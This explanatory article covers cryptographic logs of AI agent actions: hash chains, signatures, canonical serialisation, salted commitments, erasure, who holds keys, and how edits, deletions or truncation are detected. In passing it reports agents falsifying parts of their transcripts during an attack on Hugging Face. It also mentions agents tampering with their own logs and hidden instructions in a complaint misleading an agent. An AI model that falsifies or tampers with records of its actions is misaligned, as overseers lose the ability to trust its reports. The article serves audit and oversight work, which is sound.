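# What a cryptographic log of an AI agent's actions proves, and what it does not

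## Agent logs and the three guarantees

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, so its output can open a file, query a database, send a message or start another agent. An agent log records what the agent did, with one action per entry. People read it when something has gone wrong, or when an outsider wants to know whether the agent stayed within its rules.

An ordinary log is a text file or database table that anyone with write access can change without leaving a trace. A cryptographic log adds digests and signatures that reveal later changes, but they cannot show that the log was true and complete when it was written.

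*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service and sends an email. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. Someone then has to establish what happened, whether it broke a policy and who was responsible. The relevant actions include tool calls, file operations, database queries, approvals and handoffs to other agents. A log that only mentions these actions is little help. For example, if it shows a database call but omits the query and the data returned, an auditor knows only that the call took place.

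The law is starting to require records of this kind. Article 12 of the EU AI Act says that high-risk AI systems must technically allow for the automatic recording of events. This duty applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that the article does not specify which records would settle a given claim about an agent.

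### Who writes the log and who relies on it

The agent chooses the actions. The harness is the software that runs the agent. It passes text to the model, carries out the tool calls the model requests, returns the results, and usually writes the log as it goes. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and its harness. The verifier is whoever checks the log afterwards without having been present, such as an auditor, a customer, a regulator or a court.

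These parties have reasons to distrust one another. The harness wrote the log, the operator controls the harness, and the operator often has the most to lose from what the log contains. Even an honest operator will struggle to rebut a customer who alleges that an email read differently if the operator could have edited the log. The agent may also tamper with the files that record its behaviour if it can reach them. Outside investigators have already had to work under these conditions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, relied on transcripts that OpenAI supplied. The transcripts missed a small fraction of the activity, and agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of them.

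Most agent systems do little to help a verifier with this. Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a record on a scale that runs from none, through append-only storage (which blocks deletion and reordering) and hash-chained entries, to signed entries that an outsider can check without relying on the original system. Only two of the approaches they surveyed had tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

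### Digests and signatures

A hash function takes a string of bits of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, called the digest. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always yields the same digest, and changing even one comma yields a digest that looks unrelated. A verifier who holds the digest of an email can therefore check whether a copy produced a year later matches the original byte for byte.

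This works only if nobody can find a collision, which is a pair of different inputs with the same digest. Collisions must exist, since there are more possible inputs than digests, but a good hash function makes them infeasible to find. For SHA-256, a generic search would take around 2^128 attempts. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) distinguishes this property, called collision resistance, from a slightly weaker one, under which an attacker given one text cannot find a second text with the same digest.

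The weaker property would not be enough for an agent log, because the operator may be able to choose both texts. An operator who could find collisions might prepare two versions of an email with the same digest, send the damaging one, log the digest, and give the auditor the innocent one.

A digital signature ties a message to a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes the matching public key. To sign a message, the signer uses the private key to compute a tag specific to that message. Anyone can use the public key to check that the tag fits the message, and nobody can feasibly make a fitting tag without the private key. Signers normally sign a digest of the message, so a single signature can cover a log of any length.

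A message authentication code is a tag that takes less computation than a public-key signature, and the same secret key both makes and checks it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for a gateway that approves or refuses agents' requests, uses these codes for speed and acknowledges the drawback. The gateway also holds the key, so it could have produced any of the tags itself, and the audit record proves nothing to an outsider who distrusts the operator. A public-key signature can convince that outsider, provided that the operator does not hold the private key. NIST, the US standards institute, covers this use in one of its definitions of non-repudiation, which refers to a third party determining whether a given entity signed a message.

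The third party learns that someone with the private key signed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes this from proof that a person understood and intended a specific effect, which remains an open problem. A person approves a task, and the model turns it into a particular command through probabilistic reasoning that leaves no cryptographic record.

People used these tools for record-keeping long before language-model agents existed. Haber and Stornetta wanted a digital counterpart to the inventor's laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to add a page later. Their time-stamping service included information from the previous certificate in each new one, so even the service could not insert a back-dated document into the existing sequence without finding a collision. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or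 how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), a company called Surety has used the idea since 1995, and its current hash has appeared in the *New York Times*.

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) presents a scheme for protecting logs on a computer that an attacker might take over. An earlier conference version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, explains the limits of any such method. Cryptography can reveal the deletion of an entry but cannot prevent it, and an attacker who controls the machine can write anything to the log. The scheme protects entries written before the takeover. This is less useful for an agent log, where the party under suspicion may be the operator, who has controlled the machine since the first entry.

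### The definition of agent nonrepudiation

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) is mainly about research papers. Keita and Homan want each published result to come with a record that ties the numbers to the computation that produced them and that the author cannot alter or deny. They also extend this requirement to AI agents and call it agent nonrepudiation.

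Their definition starts with a designation D, a rule that picks out the actions for which someone must account, such as tool calls, file writes, messages and the starting of sub-agents. Write D(xₖ) = 1 when the rule picks out the action xₖ. A system provides agent nonrepudiation with respect to D if, for every action xₖ that an agent executed and for which D(xₖ) = 1, the record contains an entry eₖ that binds together

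- the identity αₖ of the agent that performed the action,
- the content (ιₖ, ωₖ), which is the inputs and outputs observed at the time, and
- the position of the action in the order of the session.

The binding has to be strong enough that, once the session is over, nobody can deny or alter any of this without a verifier rejecting the record and locating the altered entry. "Nobody" includes the agent and its operator. Three guarantees follow:

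- No party can later deny that the action occurred, or that the agent named in the entry performed it (existence).
- No party can later claim that the inputs or outputs were anything other than those in the entry (content).
- No party can later claim that the action came at a different point in the session (order).

People can still make such claims, but the guarantee is that the record will contradict them and that a verifier will find the record intact. The exception is that whoever holds the signing key could sign a different history, so Keita and Homan give the key to an outside service.

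The content guarantee covers only what the harness observed and logged at the time. Running the agent again may give a different result, because a model's outputs are not reproducible bit for bit on the hardware that runs it. The logged actions also don't have to form a single sequence. When several agents work at once, some actions have no order relative to each other, and the log records order only where it exists.

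Keita and Homan do not prescribe a mechanism for the binding. One option is a hash chain, in which each link is a digest of an entry together with the previous link. They also mention transparency logs, digital signatures, attestation by trusted hardware, and a sandbox with a component that mediates every action.

### Five actions and their entries

Suppose a housing association runs an agent to answer tenants' complaints. The designation covers every file read, write or deletion, every database search and every outgoing message. The agent handles a complaint about a broken boiler in flat 12, and the harness logs five actions. Each entry names the same agent, the repairs assistant.

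| Position | Action | What went in | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read a file | The name of the complaint file | The text of the tenant's complaint |
| 2 | Searched the repairs database | "Boiler, flat 12" | Records of two earlier repair visits |
| 3 | Wrote a draft | A file name and the text of the reply | Confirmation that the file exists |
| 4 | Sent an email | The tenant's address and the text of the reply | Acceptance by the mail server |
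| 5 | Deleted the draft | The name of the draft file | Confirmation that the file is gone |

A working log would normally hold digests of the longer texts in place of the texts themselves.

Suppose the tenant complains that the reply ignored the earlier visits. The existence guarantee stops the association from deleting entry 2 and claiming that the agent never searched the database. The content guarantee stops it from claiming that the search found nothing. The order guarantee stops it from excusing the reply by claiming that the search was a follow-up to the email. The draft is gone, but a verifier can still use entry 3 to check whether any copy that turns up has exactly the same text.

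All of this depends on which actions the association designated for logging. If the association had left out database searches, the log would have had four entries, each with the same three guarantees, but no record of whether the agent had looked up the flat's history.

### A committed entry and an action that happened

Under Keita and Homan's existence guarantee, no party can deny that an action occurred. Hashes and signatures show that someone committed an entry to the log before the log closed and that the entry has not changed since. To conclude that the action occurred, a reader must also assume that the software that wrote the entry had access to accurate information about the action and recorded it accurately.

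Entry 4 can be in the log even if the email was never delivered. Keita and Homan's system commits an entry before it lets the action take effect, so a network failure a moment later could leave an entry for an email that never went out. A harness that waits for the mail server's answer before writing the entry can record that the server accepted the message, but the message may still bounce. If the operator has altered the harness, entry 4 can appear in the log even though no email was sent. In each case the entry is a genuine part of the log and would pass every cryptographic check.

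Some designers accept the stronger reading. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for agents from different organisations to work together, a protected layer called the kernel holds each agent's private key and signs the entries. *InterSAGE* concludes that, if the signature and the agent's certificate chain are valid, the named agent did perform the recorded action and could deny it only by claiming that someone had compromised the kernel. The agent's own code has no access to the key, so it cannot forge an entry. But the kernel's signature on entry 4 covers only a description of an email. To conclude that the email was sent, a reader must also trust that the kernel is sound and that the mail tool reported correctly to it.

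The financial auditing standard ISA 315, which Zhao applies to agents, distinguishes occurrence, meaning the recorded events happened, from completeness, meaning every event was recorded.

The definition of agent nonrepudiation also includes completeness, because it requires an entry for *every* designated action that an agent executed. If the agent took six such actions and the harness logged five, the system fails the definition even if the five entries are securely linked. A hash chain alone cannot fix this because it links only the entries that the harness supplies. Keita and Homan therefore treat completeness as a separate requirement on the system, which must make it impossible for a designated action to take effect before its entry is in the log. Instructing the agent to log its own actions does not meet this requirement, since a bug or a dishonest operator could let an action take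 effect without an entry.

Entries can also go missing by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) found that when two writers added records to one log at the same time, 9.66% of the records disappeared without any error. With eight writers, 31.32% did. If the housing association's harness lost entry 2 this way before chaining the others, the remaining four would still form a valid chain, and the verifier would see no record of the agent's database search.

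## Writing an entry: identity, inputs and outputs

The fourth action in the housing association's session was the email to the tenant in flat 12. Its log entry has to record the agent, the inputs and outputs, and the email's place in the sequence.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format for such entries in JSON, a common way of writing data as text with a name for each value. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document on the website of the IETF, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It is not a standard, and the IETF lists it as Sharif's individual draft. The current version (01, from August 2026) expires in February 2027. The IETF's terms allow people to cite it only as "work in progress".

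The IETF also hosts two proposals that compete with Sharif's. *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) defines a format for whole agent conversations, including reasoning traces, and *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) takes agents' identities from existing authorisation systems. Formal logging standards are further along but unfinished. In September 2026, Zhao found that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage and the European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval.

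### The fields of the email entry

In Sharif's format, the email would look roughly like this:

| Content | Value for the email | Field | Required by version 01? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry and session | Two random identifiers | `record_id`, `session_id` | Yes |
| Time | 5 October 2026, 14:02:07 UTC | `timestamp` | Yes |
| Agent | Repairs assistant, software version 3.2.0 | `agent_id`, `agent_version` | Yes |
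| Strength of the agent's identity | A level from L0 to L4 | `trust_level` | Yes |
| Model | Name and version of the language model | `model_id` | No |
| Responsible person | The repairs manager | None, except for human interventions | No |
| Action | A call to the email tool | `action_type`, `action_detail` | Yes |
| Input | Digest of the address and text | `parameters_hash`, inside `action_detail` | Yes, for tool calls |
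| Result | Success | `outcome` | Yes |
| Moment of writing | Before, during or after the action | `record_phase` | Yes |
| Place in the sequence | Identifier and digest of the previous entry | `parent_record_id`, `prev_hash` | Yes |
| Writer of the entry | The harness | `recording_component` | Yes, unless the agent wrote it |
| Signature | A tag made with a private key | `signature` | No |

A second entry holds a digest of the mail server's response and points back to the call. The five actions would therefore take ten entries, plus one to open the session and one to close it.

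An `outcome` of "success" means that the action worked if the entry was written after the action, but only that the system allowed the action to go ahead if the entry was written beforehand. An auditor who overlooks `record_phase` could easily mistake permission to send the email for evidence that it was sent.

Sharif at least requires a digest of the tool's inputs. Zhao examined AIMS, an IETF working-group draft on agent identity, and found that its seven minimum audit fields include the requested action but omit details such as the recipient. A log that meets this minimum could record that the agent asked to send an email but not who it was addressed to.

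If a single digest covers all the inputs, an auditor who wants to check the recipient also needs the full text of the email. Separate digests would let the association reveal the address and withhold the text. One of Zhao's sample entries partly does this by putting the attachment's digest in its own field.

### The same data in different bytes

Hash functions work on bytes, and JSON allows many ways of writing the same data. The harness might write

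`{"tool":"send_email","to":"tenant@example.org"}`

and a database might later return

`{"to": "tenant@example.org", "tool": "send_email"}`

The two versions have identical fields and values, but the order and spacing differ, so the digests differ too. A verifier who hashes the second version will reject an entry that nobody has altered.

The remedy is canonical serialisation, a set of rules that gives each piece of data exactly one written form. The harness applies the rules before hashing, and the verifier applies them again before checking. Sharif requires the rules in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, 2020), also known as RFC 8785. They remove optional spaces, sort the fields by name, and write text and numbers as JavaScript does. RFC 8785 is an independently submitted informational document, so it is not an IETF standard either.

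JCS also fixes how numbers and characters are written, because programs can differ on these even after sorting fields and removing spaces. Python may write a repair cost as 85.0 where JavaScript writes 85, and one program may write "é" as a single character where another uses a six-character code.

JavaScript cannot represent every whole number above 2^53. It reads 9007199254740993 as 9007199254740992, so two different case numbers could have the same digest. A harness can avoid this by storing long identifiers as text.

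Developers can also get the rules wrong. The Nora Foundation's *Canonicalization (RFC 8785 JCS)* warns that two systems can agree on every field, value and type and still produce different bytes. In its example, three organisations have programs in Python, Go and JavaScript. Each organisation claims that its program follows RFC 8785, and each program passes its own tests. A harness and a verifier therefore need a shared set of test entries with known digests.

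### Changes to the format

An unaltered log can also fail verification because its developers added a field. The developer of *waxseal*, an open-source logging library for agents, describes a production system that began including more fields in its digests without marking which entries used the old set. The verifier applied the new rule to the old entries, and all of them failed.

The *waxseal* developer's other example is beads, a memory tool for agents, which accidentally shipped a database change in August 2026. After beads' developers went back to the earlier program, it would not run, because the database was at version 65 and the program supported only versions up to 53. The only workaround turned off all the safety checks. Both accounts come only from the *waxseal* developer, but the mistake in the first is easy to make.

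*waxseal* avoids it by hashing a short header with a fixed set of fields. One field holds a digest of the action's data, so developers can change the data's format without changing how they build the header. Another holds a fingerprint, a digest of a description of the header's format. If the verifier does not recognise the fingerprint, it reports the entry as "unverifiable" and reserves "broken" for entries that fail a check. An auditor still has to follow up the unverifiable entries, since someone could alter an entry and give it an unknown fingerprint.

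Sharif's own format has changed in this way. Version 00, from March 2026, had eleven mandatory fields. Version 01 added a twelfth, `record_phase`, but no field gives the version of the format (`agent_version` refers to the agent's software). Under version 01, verifiers check that every mandatory field is present, so a log written correctly under version 00 in April would fail that check in September.

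### What the digest of an email proves

If the association produces a text in 2027 that matches the digest in the email entry, it is the text that the harness hashed in 2026, but the harness may have given the mail server a different text. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording agent runs, similarly guarantees that its evidence is consistent with what the software observed crossing the system's boundary. A verifier still has to trust the part of the software that captured the evidence, and the guarantee does not cover what the model "thought".

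A mismatch is harder to interpret, because harmless handling changes bytes too. In the tests reported in *aiAuthZ*, signed image files passed verification in all 25 trials when untouched. They failed every trial after being compressed, resized, cropped or captured as screenshots, even though a person would still have recognised the image. Mail systems can likewise change line breaks or character codes. The association should therefore keep the exact bytes that the harness hashed, and the entry should make clear which bytes those were.

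If every copy is lost, the digest proves nothing about the text. The email is less likely to be lost than the database search results, because the tenant also has a copy. Only the association holds the search results, and if it loses them, an auditor cannot tell from the digest whether the search found two earlier visits or none.

Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log and says that anyone who needs them must store them in a separate system. The draft does not require anyone to keep them, so an operator could follow it exactly, keep the log for the recommended twelve months, and still have no inputs or outputs to compare with the digests.

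Running the agent again is a poor substitute, because a model's outputs vary and the model itself may have changed. *aiAuthZ* tested 15 models through a commercial service and warned that nobody could repeat the runs against a frozen model, because the providers keep changing what they serve. The paper therefore archived the raw requests and responses. If the association ran its agent again and got a nearly identical email, that email would still fail the comparison, and the failure would not show that the log was wrong.

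### Digests that give away their contents

Storing a digest in place of a text protects privacy when the text is long and nobody could guess it, but many of the values that agents handle are short or predictable.

Suppose the association emails the tenant a four-digit code for a key safe, and the harness logs a digest of the code. Anyone with a copy of the log can hash all 10,000 possible codes and see which digest matches. Sharif estimates that a SHA-256 digest takes about 0.01 milliseconds on ordinary hardware, so the search would take about a tenth of a second.

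Hashing the whole email is no safer if the association uses a standard letter. An attacker who knows the wording can hash all 10,000 versions. Hashed addresses can be guessed the same way. If the association has 3,000 tenants, an attacker needs at most 3,000 guesses to find which of them received an email. Equal inputs also give equal digests, so a reader can see that two emails went to the same address without knowing whose it is.

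Sharif writes that a digest of the full content "cannot be reversed to recover the original data", which is misleading for a key-safe code. In the same draft, Sharif tells organisations to look for personal data "even in hashed form" when someone asks for erasure, which is the safer rule.

The usual remedy is to hash the text together with a secret random value, often called a salt. If *m* is the text and *r* is a random value of 128 bits, the entry holds

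c = H(r ‖ m)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that one string follows the other. Cryptographers call *c* a commitment. An attacker now has to guess *r* as well as the code, which means up to 10,000 × 2^128 combinations, or about 3.4 × 10^42. To prove what the email contained, the association gives the verifier *r* and *m*, and the verifier recomputes *c*. The association cannot substitute another text without finding a collision.

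The harness should choose a new *r* for every value and keep it outside the log. If it reused an *r*, equal inputs would again produce equal digests, and revealing *r* for one entry would let people test guesses about the others that used it. Every *r* should also have the same length, so that nobody can dispute where *r* ends and *m* begins.

A commitment makes it harder for the tenant to check her copy of the email against the entry. She could check it against a plain digest without anyone's help, but a commitment also requires *r*, which the association could claim to have lost. One solution is to print a long random reference number in the email itself. Anyone who holds the email can then check it against a plain digest of the text, and nobody else can guess the text.

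*waxseal* offers the cruder option of removing secrets before hashing. The key-safe code never reaches the log, and the entry shows only a placeholder. This works for passwords and access keys, but it would not help in a dispute over whether the association sent the right code.

### Erasing a text and keeping the chain

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets people require an organisation to erase their data in some cases, but deleting a log entry would break the hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this problem by leaving the text out of the bytes that the chain protects.

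The *aiAuthZ* gateway keeps message contents, tool inputs and results in encrypted database columns. The digest of each row covers the decision and a digest of the content, but not the encrypted text. To erase old data, the gateway clears the encrypted columns, marks the rows as redacted, and adds an entry recording the erasure. The rows stay in place and their digests still match, so a verifier can still check the whole chain.

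The digests of the content also survive, and the *aiAuthZ* paper does not mention salting them. If the erased text was a four-digit code, anyone with the remaining row could recover it by guessing. With a commitment, the gateway could destroy *r* along with the text, and then nobody could use the value left in the chain to check guesses. An old backup of an erased column would also stay readable for as long as the gateway kept its master key, because *aiAuthZ* encrypts all its data under that one key.

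Sharif handles erasure by replacing the original entry with a "tombstone". The new text has a different digest, so the link from the next entry no longer matches. The tombstone therefore carries the original entry's digest, which verifiers accept in place of a match. However, the chain does not protect the tombstone's wording. An operator could replace an embarrassing entry with a tombstone that cites a GDPR request, and the chain would not show whether anyone had made one. The *aiAuthZ* approach leaves the operator less able to do this, because the original digest still covers the decision and its place in the sequence.

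### From a key to an agent and a person

A valid signature on the email entry shows that someone used the private key. It takes further evidence to connect that key to the repairs assistant, a particular model, a set of instructions and a responsible manager.

The link to the agent usually comes from a certificate, a statement in which an authority confirms that a public key belongs to a named party. Sharif's trust levels reflect how well the agent's identity is established. At L0 the agent has no cryptographic identity, so its name is just text. At L1 it has a key pair it generated itself, which can show that the same key signed all the entries but not whose key it was. From L2 upwards, an authority has vouched for the agent. The log's writer fills in the level, so the verifier has to check the certificate.

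One name can also cover several agents. If the repairs assistant starts a second agent to search the database and both use the same key, a verifier cannot tell from the signature which one acted. In Keita and Homan's system, each entry names both the top-level agent and the sub-agent that acted, and an entry for starting a sub-agent includes the new agent's identifier. A verifier can use these labels to reconstruct which agent started which, as long as the harness applied them correctly.

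The link to a model version is weaker. Sharif makes the model's name optional, and a signed name proves only that the harness recorded it. If the association rents the model from a provider, the provider may change the model without changing its name, as *aiAuthZ* warns. The signature would still be valid, and the association might not know.

An agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, tools and settings. Suppose a staff member deletes the repairs assistant's instruction to mention earlier visits. The agent keeps its name, key and software version, but its replies change. Sharif recommends including a digest of the configuration in the session's opening entry, though the draft does not require one. The digest is useful only if the association keeps the configuration file.

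Zhao goes further, arguing that the log must identify the model, the matching version of the tool definitions, and every control, such as an approval step, to support the claim that a deployed agent is the one the operator documented. All of these must match the versions in force. Zhao notes that NIST's draft guidance on AI documentation covers datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work, so it has no field for such controls.

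*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls for a link from every agent to a person or organisation whose identity others can check. Without one, a log can point to an agent that no party recognises as its own. *aiAuthZ* makes this link for each message. The user's software computes a tag over the user's identifier, the session, a digest of the message, a single-use number and the time. The gateway ties the session to that user, and every later tool call must quote the latest verified message. The log then shows which staff member's message the agent was working from when it sent the email. The email would appear under that person's name even if hidden instructions in the tenant's complaint had misled the agent.

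Shared accounts weaken the link further. In one of Zhao's constructed cases, a mail gateway shows an email from the agent's account that has no entry in the agent's log. The agent may have sent it by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The account name doesn't show which of these happened. The association has the same problem if the repairs assistant and the office staff all send from one repairs address. Separate credentials for each agent and person would remove much of the doubt, if the mail system records which credential it accepted.

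### Who should hold the signing key

The association could hold the key itself. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* treats a signature as a commitment to an entry's accuracy, so the tenant could use a signed entry against the association. But the signature would not convince the tenant that the entry is true, because the association could have signed a different one.

Giving the key to the agent is worse, because a misbehaving or hijacked agent could sign a false account of its own actions. *Notarized Agents* (2026) objects to the usual arrangement because the code that misbehaves also writes the log. It argues that neither the agent nor its operator should be able to forge an entry, even with full control of the software that runs the agent.

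Sharif's draft recommends that, from trust level L2, a component separate from the agent should write the entries and sign them with its own key. Sharif argues that such a component has no incentive to omit or alter anything. When the agent malfunctions, that is true only if the component's owner has no stake in the entries. In Sharif's worked example, a payment agent and the gateway that records it both have addresses at the same company. The gateway may protect the log from the agent, but the company still controls both. Sharif also tells verifiers to check signatures with the agent's public key. A verifier who did so literally would reject every genuine signature from a separate recorder.

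With Keita and Homan's outside signing service, the association's software would send only a 64-character digest, so the service would never receive the tenant's complaint and could not check whether the entry was true. The service would be a target because a thief with its key could sign anything. Keita and Homan suggest regular key changes, independent audits and several competing services.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a component that observes more because it holds the agents' credentials, and every call that needs a credential must pass through it. As it approves or refuses each call, it writes an entry naming the agent and the person whose authority the agent acts under, and signs the entry with a key that the agent never holds. Actions that need no credential, such as local file edits, do not pass through the component, but the harness can report them, and the component labels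 them as reported by the harness. In the housing association's session, the component could observe the database search and the email directly. The other three entries, for reading the complaint, writing the draft and deleting it, would be labelled as reported by the harness.

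## Chaining the entries and sealing the session

If the harness signed its five entries separately, without linking them, the housing association could still hand over only entries 1, 3, 4 and 5. Their signatures would all be valid, and nobody would see that a database search was missing. In a hash chain, each link depends on everything before it, so one signature on the last link covers the whole session.

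### From the opening record to the seal

Keita and Homan build the chain as follows.

1. Before the agent acts, an outside server signs an opening record g, called the genesis. It contains the designation D, the identity of the session and the start time. Its digest is the root of the chain, ℓ₀ = Hash(g).
2. For each designated action, the harness writes an entry eⱼ, which names the acting agent and holds digests of the content. It computes the link ℓⱼ = Hash(eⱼ ‖ ℓⱼ₋₁) and stores it beside the entry.
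3. When the session closes, the server signs the final link, ℓₙ. This signature is the seal.

In the association's session, ℓ₅ depends on e₅ and ℓ₄, ℓ₄ depends on e₄ and ℓ₃, and so on back to g.

The signed genesis fixes the designation in advance. Without it, the association could wait for a complaint, remove database searches from the designation, and then leave the search out of the log. Other chains start from a constant. Schneier and Kelsey use twenty zero bytes, and *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (2025) also uses a string of zeros. A constant is the same for every log, so something else has to tie the chain to its session. Schneier and Kelsey do this in the first entry, which records an exchange with a trusted machine.

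The verifier needs the genesis and its signature, the entries with their stored links, the seal, and the server's public key. The check runs like this:

1. Check the server's signature on g, and compute ℓ₀ = Hash(g).
2. For each entry in turn, compute Hash(eⱼ ‖ ℓⱼ₋₁) and compare it with the stored ℓⱼ. At the first mismatch, reject the log and report the place.
3. Check that the seal is a valid signature on ℓₙ. If it is not, reject the log.

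Verification takes one hash per entry and two signature checks. The verifier does not need the model, the tools or the tenant's letter, because the entries hold digests.

The harness and the verifier must still hash the same bytes. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a harness that accepts a step as finished only after an independent check. This harness avoids canonical serialisation by hashing each line of the log exactly as it is stored on disk. Any program with SHA-256 and a JSON parser can verify the chain, but verification would fail if a database reformatted the lines.

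### Tampering with the five entries

Suppose someone at the association edits the log after the server has sealed it, moving each entry together with its stored link and leaving the links unchanged.

| Change | What the verifier reads | First failure |
|---|---|---|
| Alter entry 3 | e₁, e₂, e₃′, e₄, e₅ | Place 3, because Hash(e₃′ ‖ ℓ₂) ≠ ℓ₃ |
| Delete entry 3 | e₁, e₂, e₄, e₅ | Place 3, because Hash(e₄ ‖ ℓ₂) ≠ ℓ₄ |
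| Insert x after entry 2, with link ℓₓ = Hash(x ‖ ℓ₂) | e₁, e₂, x, e₃, e₄, e₅ | Place 4, because Hash(e₃ ‖ ℓₓ) ≠ ℓ₃ |
| Swap entries 2 and 4 | e₁, e₄, e₃, e₂, e₅ | Place 2, because Hash(e₄ ‖ ℓ₁) ≠ ℓ₄ |

The swap is the one the association would want if it claimed that the database search was a follow-up to the email.

Tampering can make a genuine entry fail the check. After the deletion, the verifier reports a failure at place 3, which now holds the genuine entry for the email. After the insertion, the false entry passes, since anyone can compute a link, and the genuine entry for the draft fails. A verifier should therefore read a failure as a sign that something is wrong at or just before that place.

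The format also affects where the failure appears. In Sharif's format and in *Bounded Loops*, an entry stores only the digest of the entry before it, so a change to entry 3 shows up at entry 4. *AuditWeave* (2026), a library that records evidence about data processing, stores each event with its own digest and the digest of the event before it. It checks the event against its own digest and compares the other stored digest with the previous event's actual digest.

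A more careful editor would recompute the links. After altering entry 3, the editor computes ℓ₃′ = Hash(e₃′ ‖ ℓ₂), then ℓ₄′ = Hash(e₄ ‖ ℓ₃′), then ℓ₅′ = Hash(e₅ ‖ ℓ₄′). Every link is now valid, and verification fails only at the seal, because the server signed ℓ₅ and not ℓ₅′. The same happens with the other three changes.

The verifier then knows that the log differs from the one the server sealed, but cannot tell which entry changed. Keita and Homan's definition requires the verifier to locate the altered entry, but their construction makes this possible only if the editor leaves the later links unchanged. To narrow the search, the verifier would need a trustworthy copy of some intermediate links.

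### Why an undetected change needs a collision or a forgery

Let the genuine log be g, e₁, …, eₙ, with final link ℓₙ. Suppose a different log for the same session, ending in the link ℓ′ₘ, also passes verification. The two logs may have different lengths.

If ℓ′ₘ ≠ ℓₙ, the second log contains a valid signature on a link that the server never signed for this session, so someone forged the signature.

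If ℓ′ₘ = ℓₙ, then

Hash(e′ₘ ‖ ℓ′ₘ₋₁) = Hash(eₙ ‖ ℓₙ₋₁).

If two different logs end in the same digest, the inputs hashed to produce it either differ, which makes them a collision, or are identical. If they are identical, the last entries match and so do the links before them, because a link has a fixed length and the bytes can be divided in only one way. The same reasoning then applies one step earlier, and since the logs differ somewhere, going back far enough must lead to two different inputs with the same digest. If one log is shorter, its genesis eventually lines up with an entry in the longer one, which is also a collision as long as the format prevents a genesis from being read as an entry followed by a link.

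*MathLedger* (2026), which keeps a ledger for a machine-learning system, instead starts its proof at the first place where two ledgers differ. It shows that the links there must also differ unless someone has found a collision. Each later link includes the one before, so the difference carries forward to the head.

For their signed records of experiments, Keita and Homan put the probability that a false record passes at no more than ε_sig + ε_hash, the chance of forging a signature plus the chance of finding a hash collision. They call both chances practically zero for the schemes they use, RSA-PSS signatures and SHA-256.

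That holds for present-day computers, but a large enough quantum computer could forge RSA signatures, which matters for a log that someone may dispute in twenty years. *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence* proves its results against quantum attackers, using a signature scheme chosen to resist them. In its proofs, the binding of the evidence depends only on the hash function, so for old logs the signature that seals the session is a greater concern than the hash links between entries.

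The argument also requires the server to keep its key from the operator and to seal each session only once. If the server signed a second final link for the same session, the association could show whichever of the two sealed histories suited it. The verifier must also check the session's identity in the genesis, or the association could present the sealed log of a different session.

The protection starts when the server signs ℓₙ. Until then, the association's software can change any entry and recompute the links, and the server will still seal the result because it receives only a digest. If an agent works for a week in one session, its operator has a week to do this.

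### Chains without a seal

A session that is still running or has crashed has no seal, and many logging tools never add one. Bhardwaj and colleagues state what such a chain can do in a theorem with unusually explicit conditions.

Let r₁, …, rₙ be the rows of a log in which each row contains the digest of the previous row. If someone modifies a row rⱼ with j < n, a verifier will detect the change, *assuming that the attacker cannot recompute the rows that follow*. The altered row has a new digest, but rⱼ₊₁ still contains the old one, and the attacker could make them match only by rewriting every later row. Because rⱼ already exists, this result requires only the weaker of the two hash properties that Haber and Stornetta distinguished.

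The condition j < n leaves out the last row, because no later row holds its digest. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that this is the most attractive row to tamper with, because it holds the final verdict. Someone could make a failed run look like a success by editing that row alone, and the chain would remain consistent. In the association's log, the last row records the deletion of the draft. Without a seal, the association could change that row to say that a different file was deleted.

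Keita and Homan store each entry's link beside it. This helps only against a careless editor, because anyone who changes e₅ can also compute a new ℓ₅.

Truncating the log is even easier, because the links ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃ are consistent whether or not entries 4 and 5 exist. If the association hands over only the first three entries, the verifier sees an unbroken chain in which the agent read a complaint, searched the database and wrote a draft, with no sign that anyone sent an email.

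*BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes the same weakness in its own software, which screens AI-written plans for editing genomes and keeps a hash-chained log of its decisions. Every prefix of a valid chain is also valid, so a log with its last entries removed looks the same as one that never had them. The verifier can therefore compare the log with a head hash and entry count stored elsewhere.

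*Bounded Loops* can sometimes detect truncation without that number. Each run starts with a manifest, a fixed list of the steps it must complete, and a step with no result shows that rows are missing. This works only if the attacker cannot edit the manifest. The method also suits a fixed workflow better than the repairs assistant, which decides as it goes how many searches and emails a complaint needs.

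A log can also end early without tampering, for example because of a power cut. The *Bounded Loops* verifier can return five findings about a chain: verified, broken, partly written at the end, not chained, or chained only from some point onwards. It reports separately on whether the head matches a copy kept elsewhere and whether the log covers every attempt claimed for the run. When it cannot carry out a check, it returns an error, so that an automated process does not treat missing evidence as a pass.

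The theorem also assumes that the attacker cannot recompute the later rows. Anyone who controls the storage can do so, because computing a link requires no secret. The association's database administrator could change the search results in entry 2 and recompute ℓ₂ to ℓ₅. The altered log would pass every check except one against a seal or an outside copy of the head.

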